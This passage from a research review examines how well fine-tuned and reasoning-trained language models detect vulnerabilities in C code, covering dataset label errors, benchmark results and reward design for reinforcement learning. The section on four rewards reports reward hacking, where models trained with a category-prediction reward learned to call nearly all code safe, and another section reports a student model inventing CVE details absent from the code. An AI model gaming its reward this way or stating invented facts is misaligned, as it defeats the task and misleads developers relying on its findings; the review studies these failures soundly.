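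The confirmed defect also doesn't have to be the one in the CVE record, or one that an attacker can reach. A comparison with Risse and colleagues' labels for BigVul shows the effect of this looser standard. The agent disagreed with the labels on 21 of 92 functions, and in 17 of those cases it had confirmed a defect in a function labeled secure.

The standard also matters for pairs, because Zhang and Chen confirm a label even if the defect remains after the fix. A model that flagged both versions of such a function would be right about the code, but the pair would count as both-flagged.

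PrimeVul's CWE categories are less reliable than its vulnerable labels. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compared 88 PrimeVul examples with its own hand-checked data from the Linux kernel, and the categories agreed in only 61 (69%). Some of the other 27 may be defensible, since more than one category can fit the same flaw, as with Heartbleed. The errors affect studies that ask a model to name the type of flaw, but not those that only ask whether code is vulnerable.

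Zibaeirad and Vieira also report a 75% "label conflict rate" in PrimeVul and MegaVul, a similar dataset. They describe a conflict as one CVE number attached to both vulnerable and safe functions. PrimeVul assigns CVE numbers this way by design, so the 75% does not measure how many labels are wrong.

### Undiscovered flaws in safe functions

Croft and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Zhang and Chen checked only functions labelled vulnerable. The safe labels are harder to check because no test can prove that a function has no flaw. "Safe" usually means that nobody had reported a problem when researchers collected the data.

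Some functions labeled safe are certainly vulnerable. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that were labeled safe when a commit fixed something else in the same file, then labeled vulnerable from a later commit, after someone had discovered the flaw. They also cite their earlier study, in which such hidden vulnerabilities outnumbered the known ones by at least two to one. PrimeVul's unchanged functions could be mislabeled in the same way.

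Even a few vulnerable functions mislabeled as benign could distort a good detector's score. Suppose about 25 of the functions labeled benign in PrimeVul's test set, or one in 1,000, are actually vulnerable. If a detector flagged all 25, those correct warnings would be counted as false alarms and make up a fifth of the 126 that the Vulnerability Detection Score allows.

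## Experiments with fine-tuning on labelled functions

Ding and colleagues counted more than ten detectors that researchers had trained or tested on the flawed older datasets BigVul, CVEfixes, Devign or DiverseVul. Their experiment was important because it tested the same models on both an older dataset and a cleaner one.

### The 2024 PrimeVul experiment

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models: CodeT5 (60 million parameters), CodeBERT and UniXcoder (which are the same size), and StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 (7 billion each). They updated all the weights along with a classification head. For each model, they trained one copy on BigVul and another on PrimeVul, with ten passes through the training data for the smaller models and four for the larger ones.

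| Model | F1, trained and tested on BigVul | F1, trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | F1, trained and tested on PrimeVul | VD-S, PrimeVul only | Pair-correct rate, PrimeVul only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.93% | 5.82% | 19.70% | 89.93% | 1.06% |
| CodeBERT | 62.88% | 4.49% | 20.86% | 88.78% | 1.77% |
| UniXcoder | 65.46% | 1.94% | 21.43% | 89.21% | 1.60% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26% | 3.09% | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% |
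| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30% | 1.91% | 19.61% | 91.51% | 3.01% |

StarCoder2 had the best F1 on BigVul, at 68.26%. The same BigVul-trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul, and a copy trained on PrimeVul reached only 18.05%. Accuracy was between 95% and 98% in every case, so it would not have shown these differences.

Some of the drop comes from the lower base rate in PrimeVul, which reduces precision and therefore F1. The BigVul-trained models also flagged almost nothing in PrimeVul, and not simply because their thresholds were too high. They still missed 95% to 97% of the vulnerable functions under the Vulnerability Detection Score, which resets the threshold.

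Training on PrimeVul made the models better than chance. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, they found 8% to 11% of the vulnerable functions, while random guessing would find 0.5%. StarCoder2 could pick out functions that resembled vulnerable ones, but patching them hardly changed whether the model flagged them. In the test pairs, it flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable functions and 9.4% of the fixed versions. Its false positive rate on the 25,216 benign functions was much lower, since its accuracy and F1 imply about 160 false alarms, or 0.6%.

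Out of 564 pairs, StarCoder2 labelled six more correctly than in reverse, a net score of only about 1%. None of the other four models did better.

### Remedies that failed

Ding and colleagues first suspected that the model did poorly because PrimeVul has about 32 benign functions for every vulnerable one. They retrained UniXcoder with the penalty for errors on vulnerable functions multiplied by 5, 20, 30 and 40. The model then flagged more functions, and F1 rose slightly. But the share of pairs in which it flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version also rose, from 12% to between 18% and 26%, and it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions at the 0.5% false-positive limit.

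They then tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar internal representations to some inputs and different ones to others. The first version pulled each function towards a slightly altered copy of itself and pushed it away from other functions, whatever their labels. The second version pushed functions apart only if one was vulnerable and the other was safe. This version raised UniXcoder's F1 from 21.43% to 24.46% and its pair-correct rate from 1.60% to 2.30%, but slightly worsened its Vulnerability Detection Score.

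A much larger model did no better. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Ding and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on all of PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions and three times as many benign ones. It got 1.24% of the pairs right and swapped the labels in 2.48%, which is worse than the same model did with prompting alone. However, their budget allowed only one pass through part of the data, and the model labelled both versions safe in 91% of pairs, which they attribute to safe examples being the majority in training.

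### Unrelated safe functions and patched ones

If fine-tuned models mostly recognise the kind of function that tends to be vulnerable, their scores should depend heavily on which safe functions are in the data. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* by changing only the safe half of the data. They took about 24,700 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, DiverseVul and part of CVEfixes and built two datasets. One combined these functions with their patched versions, and the other combined them with unrelated safe functions. They then used LoRA to fine-tune five models, with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on each dataset.

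With unrelated safe functions in both training and testing, the models reached F1 scores of 78% to 84%. The same models flagged 94% to 95% of patched functions as vulnerable.

That false positive rate may be an overestimate. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, yet the models' recall was about 97% on the test with patches and 80% to 85% on the other. A likely reason is that Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately, so many vulnerable functions in the patch test had been training examples in the other dataset. A model that has memorized a vulnerable function would probably flag its near-identical patched version too.

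Training directly on the patches avoids this problem but helped only a little. Accuracy was 56% to 58%, in a test where answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored about 57%. The models could tell the versions apart to some extent, since their recall exceeded their false positive rate by 5 to 11 percentage points.

In a further test with complete pairs, Huang and colleagues grouped the pairs by how similar the two versions were. Accuracy was 51% to 54% on the most similar pairs and 58% to 64% on the least similar. They point out that small patches are harder to judge even for a human expert. But small patches like the one for `greet` are common in security work.

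### Tests on other datasets

A developer's code will differ from any training set, so testing a detector on a separately built dataset is closer to real use than testing it on held-out functions from the dataset it was trained on. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained several detectors on four datasets and tested each detector on all four. One detector, LineVul, was a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned for vulnerability detection. After training on BigVul, it scored 91% F1 on BigVul, 13% on ICVul (a smaller set built from commits that fix vulnerabilities), 2% on Devign and 0% on the artificial programs in Juliet.

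Some of the other transfer scores are weak evidence that the models can detect vulnerabilities, even though they look respectable. LineVul trained on Juliet scored 54% F1 on Devign, where nearly half of the functions are vulnerable, but flagging every function would have scored about 63%. LineVul's precision was 46%, roughly what it would have got by choosing functions at random.

Lu and Lagaisse also collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards, after all the training data. They included the other functions in the affected files, which gave 13,326 functions, about 2% of them vulnerable. The four versions of LineVul scored between 3.9% and 6.9% F1. The version trained on Devign scored lowest, and found every vulnerability only by flagging nearly every function. The version trained on BigVul scored highest, but it found just 35% of the vulnerable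 functions and 96% of its warnings were wrong. No version got more than 5.4% of the 263 pairs right.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging transfer results in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. They trained six small models on eight datasets and tested them on BenchVul, a new benchmark with 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Seven researchers checked 275 of these pairs and judged 92% correct. The table gives UniXcoder's accuracy after training on six of the datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

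| Training data | Held-out part of the same dataset | BenchVul | C and C++ functions in BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

Fine-tuning on BigVul gave the best score on the dataset's own held-out functions and the worst on BenchVul. Datasets with more accurate labels generally transferred better. This pattern also holds for the C and C++ functions alone, so the languages that BenchVul contains and BigVul lacks don't fully explain it.

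Li and colleagues built TitanVul, the training set that transferred best, by pooling seven public datasets, removing duplicates and having language models review each remaining fix. One model assessed whether the change fixed a real vulnerability, a second criticised the assessment, and a third gave the final score. This left 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes. UniXcoder trained on the pooled data without this filter reached 64.7% on BenchVul, so the filter added 12 percentage points.

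Every safe function in BenchVul is a patched one, so an accuracy of 76.7% corresponds to a net score of about 53%. The models that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul had net scores of about 1% or less. Better training data probably explains part of this difference, but BenchVul also seems to be an easier test. On held-out functions from TitanVul itself, the same model's accuracy was only 58.4%, a net score of 17%.

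BenchVul is probably easier partly because Li and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities that a reader can understand from one function. When they had too few real examples of a weakness, they had a language model write more. Their procedure has the model add comments to the fixed version explaining what was wrong and how the change repairs it. If those comments remained in the test functions, a detector could find the answer by reading them. Accuracy ranged from 93% for SQL injection to 58% for use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released.

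Li and colleagues then added 100 generated vulnerable examples per weakness to TitanVul, and accuracy on BenchVul rose to 87.4%. This figure is weaker evidence about real code, because the same generator produced part of the test. For hard-coded credentials, where accuracy rose from 60% to 83%, the team had found only 21 real examples, so at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable test functions must be artificial. Accuracy on real C and C++ code is therefore probably closer to the 73% in the table than to 87%, and possibly lower.

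### CWE-Trace: 15 fine-tuned models on the Linux kernel

Zibaeirad and Vieira varied the model and the training data together. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains a vulnerable and a patched version of the code for each of 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, making 834 samples. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security. The vulnerabilities in 628 samples date from before 2025 and those in the other 206 from 2025, so the researchers can compare older flaws with ones that the models are unlikely to have seen.

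A sample can contain several functions, along with type definitions and macros. One example is CVE-2024-41010, where the kernel used a Boolean field to record whether an object was in use, although several users could hold it at once. The function that sets the field looks correct without the field's definition, which is in another file.

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight untuned models. They also used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets each: PrimeVul, MegaVul, Devign, VDISC and the version of BigVul used for LineVul. Each model judged every sample twice, first without help and then with a hint naming the CWE category to check for. They counted answers without a usable verdict as wrong.

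#### Accuracy and bias

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that always gives the same answer, since both score 50% on equal numbers of vulnerable and patched samples. Zibaeirad and Vieira therefore calculate a bias index, which they call the Directional Failure Index:

bias index = accuracy on vulnerable samples − accuracy on patched samples.

On this index, a model that flags everything scores +100 points and one that clears everything scores −100. If a model answers every question, the index is twice its flag rate minus 100, so it measures how readily the model flags code. Accuracy then depends only on the net score, which measures how well the model tells the versions apart.

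Six of the eight untuned models had an overall accuracy between 49% and 52.1%. The other two scored lower, largely because they left many questions unanswered. Models with similar accuracy sometimes had opposite biases. On the older samples, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 flagged nearly everything as vulnerable (a bias index of +94.8), while GPT-4.1-mini flagged almost nothing (−85.5). Both were about 50% accurate, and their biases hardly changed on the 2025 samples.

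Fine-tuning changed these tendencies but did not make the models better at detecting vulnerabilities. Llama 3.1's results on the older samples are a clear example.

| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on | Bias index | Accuracy | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | −41.4 | 49.7% | 100% |
| BigVul | −88.1 | 45.6% | 92.3% |
| PrimeVul | −92.4 | 47.9% | 95.5% |
| MegaVul | −53.2 | 48.4% | 94.8% |
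| VDISC | +86.3 | 49.5% | 99.0% |
| Devign | −3.7 | 1.8% | 4.1% |

Training on PrimeVul made the model label almost every function as safe, and training on VDISC made it label almost every function as vulnerable. Neither improved its accuracy. The version trained on Devign mostly stopped giving usable answers.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy from 11.9% to between 40% and 50%. Much of this gain came from answering more questions. The untuned model answered only about a third of them, while the tuned model answered most and was right about half the time. The best overall accuracy among all 15 tuned models was 50.4%.

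Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that a base model's original bias "dominates" fine-tuning. Their figures fit this poorly, since Llama strongly favoured "safe" before fine-tuning on VDISC and favoured "vulnerable" even more strongly afterwards. The figures better support the conclusion that fine-tuning moved the threshold for calling a function vulnerable, sometimes a long way, but barely changed how well the models told vulnerable functions from safe ones.

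#### Two inconsistencies in the results

The DeepSeek comparison mixes two model sizes. The tuned versions have 32 billion parameters, but the only untuned DeepSeek in the results has 7 billion. Zibaeirad and Vieira report that fine-tuning reduced DeepSeek's accuracy by 0.6 to 29.1 percentage points on the 2025 samples, but those figures match the older samples, measured against the 7-billion-parameter model. Without a result for the untuned 32-billion-parameter model, readers can't tell whether tuning harmed it. The Qwen and Llama comparisons do use the same model before and after tuning.

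The figures for naming the exact CWE category also disagree. According to the abstract, the models' first guess was right less than 1.3% of the time. In the results section, GPT-4.1-mini scores 14.71% on the 2025 samples. The abstract may be referring to the older samples, which cover 74 categories instead of 19, but the paper doesn't say so.

Even 14.71% is a poor result. The published counts imply that about 35 of the 103 vulnerabilities from 2025 are use-after-free flaws, so answering "use-after-free" every time would have scored about 34%. Fine-tuning on VDISC, which labels only five categories, raised accuracy on those categories by 27 to 33 percentage points, but this gain is based on 15 samples, and the models did not improve on other categories.

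#### Prior exposure and samples with several functions

About 60% of the older vulnerabilities in CWE-Trace also appear in at least one of the training datasets. The models did no better on these than on the rest, which suggests that they hadn't memorised them. Qwen3-4B trained on the BigVul data, for example, improved by 33.2 percentage points on vulnerabilities in its training data and by 36.0 on the others.

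Zibaeirad and Vieira explain that samples can share a CVE number without sharing a function. For all eight overlapping vulnerabilities they checked in the BigVul data, the vulnerable function was in the part held back from training. They estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples gave the models nothing useful to memorise, but their own counts support at most 49% (137 samples), made up of 88 with a wrong CWE category and 49 affected by the held-back functions. A wrong category also wouldn't stop a model from memorising that a function is vulnerable.

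The null result is weak evidence about leakage in general, because a model that classifies nearly every function as safe will do the same for functions it was trained on. The result also does not rule out an effect from the exact copies in datasets such as CVEfixes.

On the older vulnerabilities, the tuned models had similar average results on samples with several functions or files (43.3%) and on single functions (41.7%). The 2025 portion has only 17 vulnerabilities that span several functions or files, too few for a useful comparison. The two groups also contain different vulnerabilities, so the comparison does not show how including the surrounding code would change a model's results on the same flaw.

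### The case that fine-tuning could still work

Supporters of fine-tuning could argue that these experiments tested weak versions of it. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Huang and colleagues trained only LoRA corrections, as did Zibaeirad and Vieira. Much of the training data in CWE-Trace had unreliable labels, and its models learned mainly from isolated functions but were tested on longer samples, with no solved examples in the prompt.

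In CWE-Trace, Zibaeirad and Vieira also tested tuned models on a balanced selection from the training data, and accuracy was still near 50%. They take this as a sign of weak and biased training labels. It also means the models had not learned to classify even the examples they trained on, so we can infer little from their failure on new kernel code about what more effective training could achieve.

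The objections don't apply equally to every study. Ding and colleagues updated all the weights of their open models and used mostly correct labels, but the models still could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. LoRA is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. Label quality is a better-supported explanation, because models trained on TitanVul transferred well. The strongest objection is probably about model size, because none of these experiments fully fine-tuned a large recent model on clean pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

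The flaw may also have been missing from the models' input. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) attributes a significant part of the drop on unfamiliar code to short context windows, along with label noise, duplicates and unbalanced data. CodeBERT, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long function is cut off. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Learning to Focus* that cutting PrimeVul's test functions to this length kept only 62% of the vulnerability-related tokens.

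They tried to fix this by shortening each function before passing it to the detector. One model learns from past commits which lines security fixes tend to change, then predicts such lines in new functions. Static analysis adds the code that affects those lines or depends on them, and the detector trains on this selection. For `greet`, a good selection would keep the array, the length and the call to `memcpy`.

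On PrimeVul, CodeT5's F1 rose from 21% to 42% and its pair-correct rate from 1.4% to 28.3%, with only 1.8% of pairs reversed. CodeBERT's Vulnerability Detection Score, where lower is better, fell from 90% to 53%. Small models can therefore learn much more from labelled functions than the 2024 results suggested, at least when another model first identifies the relevant lines.

These detectors would still be hard to use on a whole project. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Zheng and colleagues' best detector would find about 47 of the 100 vulnerabilities in the imagined project of 100,000 functions, up from 11, but 91% of its warnings would be wrong.

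## Experiments with training models to reason about vulnerabilities

Training on labels alone rewards a detector equally for flagging `greet` whether it detected the missing length check or only the call to `memcpy`. Several teams have therefore trained models to write an analysis before giving a verdict. They hoped that a model that has to explain the flaw would also base its verdict on it, and so change the verdict when a patch removes the flaw.

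### Three ways to train on written analyses

The simplest way to train a model to reason about vulnerabilities is supervised fine-tuning on good analyses. A strong teacher model writes analyses of the functions in the training set, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce them word by word.

Preference training adds bad examples. Each item pairs a good analysis with a bad analysis of the same code, and training makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures this change against a frozen copy of the student. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no such copy and combines the comparison with ordinary imitation of the good analysis. With both methods, researchers usually collect the analyses before training, so the examples stay the same while the student changes.

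Reinforcement learning instead trains the student on its own current answers. The most common method here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The student writes several analyses of one function, a reward system scores them, and training compares each score with the others in the group.

Suppose the student writes four analyses of the unpatched `greet`. One finds the missing length check and scores +1. Two call the function safe, one complains about something unrelated, and all three score −1. The group's average is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

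advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation.

The advantage is about 1.73 for the correct analysis and −0.58 for each of the others. Training makes the words of the correct analysis more probable and those of the other three less probable. If all four had scored −1, as often happens on a task where small models usually fail, every advantage would be zero and the student would learn nothing from that function.

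### OpenVul's data and judge

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) compared all three kinds of training on one small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They call both their framework and its best model OpenVul.

They took pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and a similar dataset, SecVulEval, and removed duplicates and comments. They supplemented each function with code it depends on, such as type definitions, macros, global variables and the functions it calls. The functions average 729 tokens, and the added context averages 1,270. Two of the researchers inspected 400 samples and found the context more than 95% accurate. However, it does not include the function's callers, so the context for `greet` still would not show whether every caller had already checked the length.

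The researchers split the data by commit date, which left 985 pairs for testing. Each model analysed every function eight times, and the pair-correct rate is the average over these attempts.

A model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers using the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. To be marked correct, an analysis of vulnerable code had to explain the real cause of the flaw. An analysis of patched code was marked correct unless it claimed the same flaw was still there. The researchers checked 400 of the judge's decisions by hand and found one mistake. A second judge, not used in training, gave the final model almost the same score.

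### Analyses written with the answer in view

Before reinforcement learning, the student model needs good analyses to learn from. Li, Yu and Wang tried two ways of getting them, both with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the teacher.

In rejection sampling, the teacher saw only the code. It wrote eight analyses of each function, and the researchers kept those that the judge accepted. This loses many of the hardest functions, because the teacher never gets them right.

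In rationalisation, the teacher also saw the CVE description, the commit message and the patch, and had to write as though it had found the flaw unaided. Earlier projects used this method because it produces an analysis for nearly every function. But the student trained with rejection sampling got about three times as many pairs right as the one trained with rationalisation (a reported relative improvement of 201.7%).

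The student trained on rationalised analyses invented CVE numbers and types of vulnerability that had nothing to do with the code. Its teacher had been given facts that were not in the code, and the student learned to state such facts without access to them, even though the instructions had forbidden the teacher to mention the CVE record or the patch. When the researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the student improved by 37% but still performed far worse than with rejection sampling.

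In an earlier project, *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their teacher model the CVE record for a Python function that writes user data to a log. The teacher's analysis identifies the flaw as CVE-2023-1786 and says it affects versions of the cloud-init software before 23.1.2. Nobody could work out those details from the function alone. A student model that learns to write such sentences will also write them about new code, where it has no record to consult.

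### Four rewards

For the reinforcement learning stage, Li, Yu and Wang compared four ways of scoring an analysis.

| Reward | What the analysis must get right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The verdict, vulnerable or safe | Worse than before reinforcement learning |
| Prediction | The CWE category, or one directly above or below it | Model called nearly everything safe |
| Reasoning | The cause of the flaw, according to the judge | Up to 18.9% of pairs correct |
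| Specification | Type, location and explanation, graded separately | 21.1% of pairs correct |

The detection reward fails because the model often reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In a sample of 400 answers from the untuned model, 138 correctly called the code vulnerable, but the published percentages imply that only about 15 of these identified the actual cause. Rewarding the label alone gives the other 123 or so full reward, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning behind them.

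The prediction reward was meant to be stricter but made things worse. Naming the right category is much harder than calling code safe. Under GRPO, the student often gets every answer in a group wrong when the function is vulnerable, and it learns nothing from that group. On the patched version, it gives some correct "safe" answers, and training makes these more likely. Over thousands of functions, this pushes the student towards calling everything safe. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

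Nie, Li and colleagues (*VulnLLM-R*, 2025) independently ran into the same problem. Their reward had four levels, and the highest required both the right verdict and the right category. After GRPO, the share of vulnerabilities their model missed rose sharply. They also trained only on functions that their teacher models had failed on, which probably made groups in which every sampled answer was wrong more common. They left reinforcement learning for future work.

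The reasoning reward removes most of the credit for lucky guesses, since the analysis has to match the known cause. The specification reward goes further and grades three things:

reward = 0.4 × type + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × explanation.

The vulnerability type scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The location and explanation each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and count only when the type is right. For the unpatched `greet`, an analysis that reports an out-of-bounds write, points to `memcpy` and explains the missing check would get 1.0. One with the right type and line but a wrong explanation would get 0.6, and a "safe" verdict would get −0.4. The student can therefore learn from differences between two answers that both name the right type. The drawback is that a language model has to write a separate checklist for every training sample.

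*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar graded reward, the same small model and a dataset built in much the same way. Its team included all three OpenVul researchers. To counter the tendency to answer "safe", they increased both the rewards and the penalties on vulnerable code. They also gave more weight to functions that the student rarely got right. Together, the two changes raised the pair-correct rate from 19.9% to 22.6%, while either one alone added less than one percentage point.

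### How much the training helped

The table gives the results on the 985 pairs as percentages. "Flagged" means the model reported the flaw that the patch fixed, and "cleared" means it did not, even if it reported another flaw.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 7.45 | 1.18 | 87.61 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher's analyses | 14.95 | 2.39 | 79.70 | 2.97 | 11.98 |
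| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 16.94 | 2.89 | 76.05 | 4.11 | 12.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenVul | 21.08 | 4.94 | 68.91 | 5.08 | 16.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, VULPO | 22.60 | 5.38 | 65.77 | 6.24 | 16.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the teacher) | 21.55 | 3.48 | 69.37 | 5.61 | 15.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.50 | 3.59 | 71.95 | 1.95 | 20.55 |

OpenVul improved on the untuned model by 13.6 percentage points, which Li, Yu and Wang describe as a 183% relative improvement. VULPO improved on it by 15.2 points, which the VULPO team describe as 203%. More than half of OpenVul's gain came from imitating the teacher's analyses. Reinforcement learning added about six points but took roughly 384 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for all the supervised and preference training.

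The net score rose from 3.7% for the untuned model to 16% for OpenVul, which is a real improvement in telling the two versions apart.

OpenVul's score for pairs correct was also within 1.5 points of that of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best untuned large model in its comparison. Both models found about 26% of the flaws in the vulnerable versions, but OpenVul wrongly flagged the flaw as still present in 10% of the patched versions, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1. VULPO scored 0.1 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 on pairs correct but made this error in 11.6% of the patched versions. The small models find as many flaws as the large one but are about twice as likely to flag code that has been fixed.

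The large models in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how a specialised small model would compare with a current general one. OpenVul's score is very close to its teacher's. A better teacher might raise the score, but neither study tried one.

#### Choices that changed the result

DPO kept improving as the student trained longer on the teacher's analyses beforehand, and its pair-correct rate was 34.9% higher (in relative terms) after five passes than after one. GRPO, however, did best after about three passes. With five, its final score was 9.1% lower, and the share of pairs it got right at least once in eight attempts fell sharply.

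Li, Yu and Wang attribute this to a loss of variety. A student model trained for too long on the teacher's answers gives much the same answer every time, so GRPO has little to compare. Their example is CVE-2024-46769, where kernel code stores the result of a memory allocation without checking that the allocation succeeded. After three passes and reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning covered the case where memory runs out, and it found the flaw, while the version with five passes missed it.

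They also tried removing the pairs that the student always or never got right, since these seem to give GRPO no training signal. This lowered the pair-correct rate from 18.8% to 16.0%, perhaps because functions that the student fails on at first become useful later in training. Starting with easy pairs and moving on to hard ones made no difference. Keeping both versions of a function in the same training batch helped by about one point on the reduced data but by only 0.1 on the full data, which is too little to count as evidence of a benefit.

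### Why other reasoning models scored higher on their own tests

Weyssow and colleagues report much better figures for R2Vul than any in the table above. They used ORPO to train on analyses from a teacher model, which wrote a valid analysis for the true label and a flawed one for the opposite label. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 76.8% on C and 85.5% on Java.

The 76.8% result on C is 17.5% higher, in relative terms, than that of MSIVD, an earlier model with 13 billion parameters, but this comparison is weak because MSIVD flagged almost every function as vulnerable. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model with an ordinary classification head scored 73.9% on C, only about three points lower.

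R2Vul's test set also has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, and many of the safe ones are unrelated to the vulnerable ones. Label-only detectors score well under those conditions too. When Weyssow and colleagues added safe Java functions until there were ten for every vulnerable one, R2Vul's F1 fell to 39.2%, still above the classification head's 33.2%. If recall stayed at 92%, as it should because the vulnerable functions didn't change, about three-quarters of R2Vul's warnings were wrong.

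On OpenVul's pairs, the 7-billion-parameter R2Vul model got 3.8% right and reversed 9.6%. The test may be unfair to R2Vul, which learned from single functions without context, so Li, Yu and Wang also applied its training method to Qwen3-4B. That model got 5.4% right and reversed 8.0%, which was worse than it did without any such training. They attribute this to the rationalised analyses, which is consistent with their experiment on the two kinds of teacher data.

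VulnLLM-R avoids rationalisation. Nie and colleagues had two teacher models analyse each function eight times and kept only the analyses that reached the right answer. When every attempt failed, they gave the teacher models general written advice about that type of flaw and tried again, which yielded around 30% more training data. They report that their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed both open and commercial reasoning models. However, three-quarters of their test samples are artificial Java programs from the Juliet test suite.

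VulnLLM-R got 5.1% of OpenVul's pairs right and reversed 3.6%. Li, Yu and Wang suggest that its training data was weaker because Nie and colleagues checked the teacher models' CWE categories but not their explanations. This is plausible but untested, because Li, Yu and Wang did not include VulnLLM-R's base model in the comparison or retrain it on better-filtered analyses.

The two teams also disagree about which safe functions to train on. Nie and colleagues found that using only patched functions as safe examples encouraged shortcuts, and that some patches had not fully fixed the flaw, so they added ordinary safe functions. OpenVul was trained only on pairs and did much better on pairs, but nobody has tested it on ordinary functions.

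#### SecCodePRM's 93.7%

*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the best result. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scores code for safety without writing any analysis. The model reads a function in short blocks, gives each block a safety score, and combines the scores so that the riskiest blocks count most. The training labels come mainly from the patch. Blocks of the vulnerable version are labeled unsafe if the patch changed them, and all blocks of the fixed version are labeled safe.

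Yu and colleagues report that this model classified 93.66% of PrimeVul's pairs correctly and labeled both versions safe in the other 6.34%, so it raised no false alarms on patched functions. Its accuracy was only 72% on SVEN, which has more reliable labels, and that test covered just four CWE categories. Its F1 was 55.7% at identifying the unsafe blocks in PrimeVul from partial code.

These results are hard to reconcile. The paper also lists 854 vulnerable functions in the paired test set, although PrimeVul's two releases have 564 and 435 test pairs. The high score may come from how the researchers divide functions into blocks. Their procedure merges some neighbouring blocks only if both have the same label. If they prepared the test functions this way too, the divisions could reveal which version was vulnerable. It is unclear from the paper whether they did. Until another team reproduces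 the result, it is weak evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

### The pairs that still fail

In a single attempt, OpenVul fails on 79% of pairs of vulnerable and patched code. It reports the flaw in neither version for 69% of all pairs, in both versions for 5%, and only in the patched version for another 5%.

The models do better when given eight tries at each pair. OpenVul got 47% of pairs right at least once and failed every try on the other 53%, while VULPO got 54% right at least once. But a developer would not know which of the eight answers to believe, so these figures measure what the models can sometimes produce, not what a user would get.

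The failures depend on the type of flaw. In VULPO's tests, its model and the large ones did fairly well on integer overflows and on unchecked buffer copies like the one in `greet`. VULPO had a clear lead on use-after-free flaws and race conditions, where the order of events matters. All the models did poorly on improper access control, where the mistake is usually a missing permission check and the model has to infer from the rest of the program that one was needed.

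Some of the successes may also come from memory, because the models could have seen older vulnerabilities during pretraining. The VULPO paper therefore tests the models on 31 pairs from after every model's training cutoff. The ranking was similar, and VULPO remained competitive with the large models. This is evidence against memory as the main explanation, but with 31 pairs, a single pair changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

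OpenVul's precision is an upper bound. If a model reports an unrelated flaw in patched code, the judge does not count it as a false alarm, because nobody knows whether the code has other flaws. Li, Yu and Wang acknowledge this. Their published rates imply a precision of 72%, so at least 28% of the warnings that the judge counts are wrong. That exceeds the 20% that a quarter of the developers Microsoft surveyed would accept, even though half the functions in the test are vulnerable. A developer would also have to read the warnings about unrelated flaws, and the study does not report how many there were.

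Training a model on explanations is not clearly better than training a well-designed detector on labels. Zheng and colleagues' small CodeT5 detector, which reads only the lines a second model selects, had a net score of 26.5% on PrimeVul's pairs, compared with 16% for OpenVul. However, its task was easier because it didn't have to describe the flaw. No study has yet trained a model to write analyses from lines selected this way.

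## Experiments with prompting

Prompting doesn't require the labelled functions, hardware and access to model weights that training does, so anyone can try it on the largest commercial models as soon as they come out. Researchers have tested methods ranging from a single question about one function to long chains of model calls to look up past vulnerabilities, debate the code or trace data through a project.

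### Early results

In 2024, Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PrimeVul's original 564 test pairs. They gave each model two prompts, one with a safe and a vulnerable example and one that asked for chain-of-thought reasoning. The table gives the results as percentages of pairs.

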